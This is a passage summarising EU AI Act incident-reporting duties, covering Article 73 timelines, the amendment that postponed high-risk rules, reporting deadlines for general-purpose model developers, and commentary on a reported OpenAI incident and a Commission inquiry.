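artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the duty to report, and Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from the same day. But the duty covers only providers of high-risk systems, which include some AI used in medicine, hiring and critical infrastructure. EU governments approved an amendment to the Act in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment postponed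 the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others. Providers will therefore probably have little to report under Article 73 before those dates. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the amendment mostly delays the rules and leaves the Act's real problems unsolved.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report to the Commission's AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. For the disruption and the death, a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough, so the company cannot wait to finish its reruns.

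Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, which it did, but may not cover future incidents of this kind. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many recent incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.
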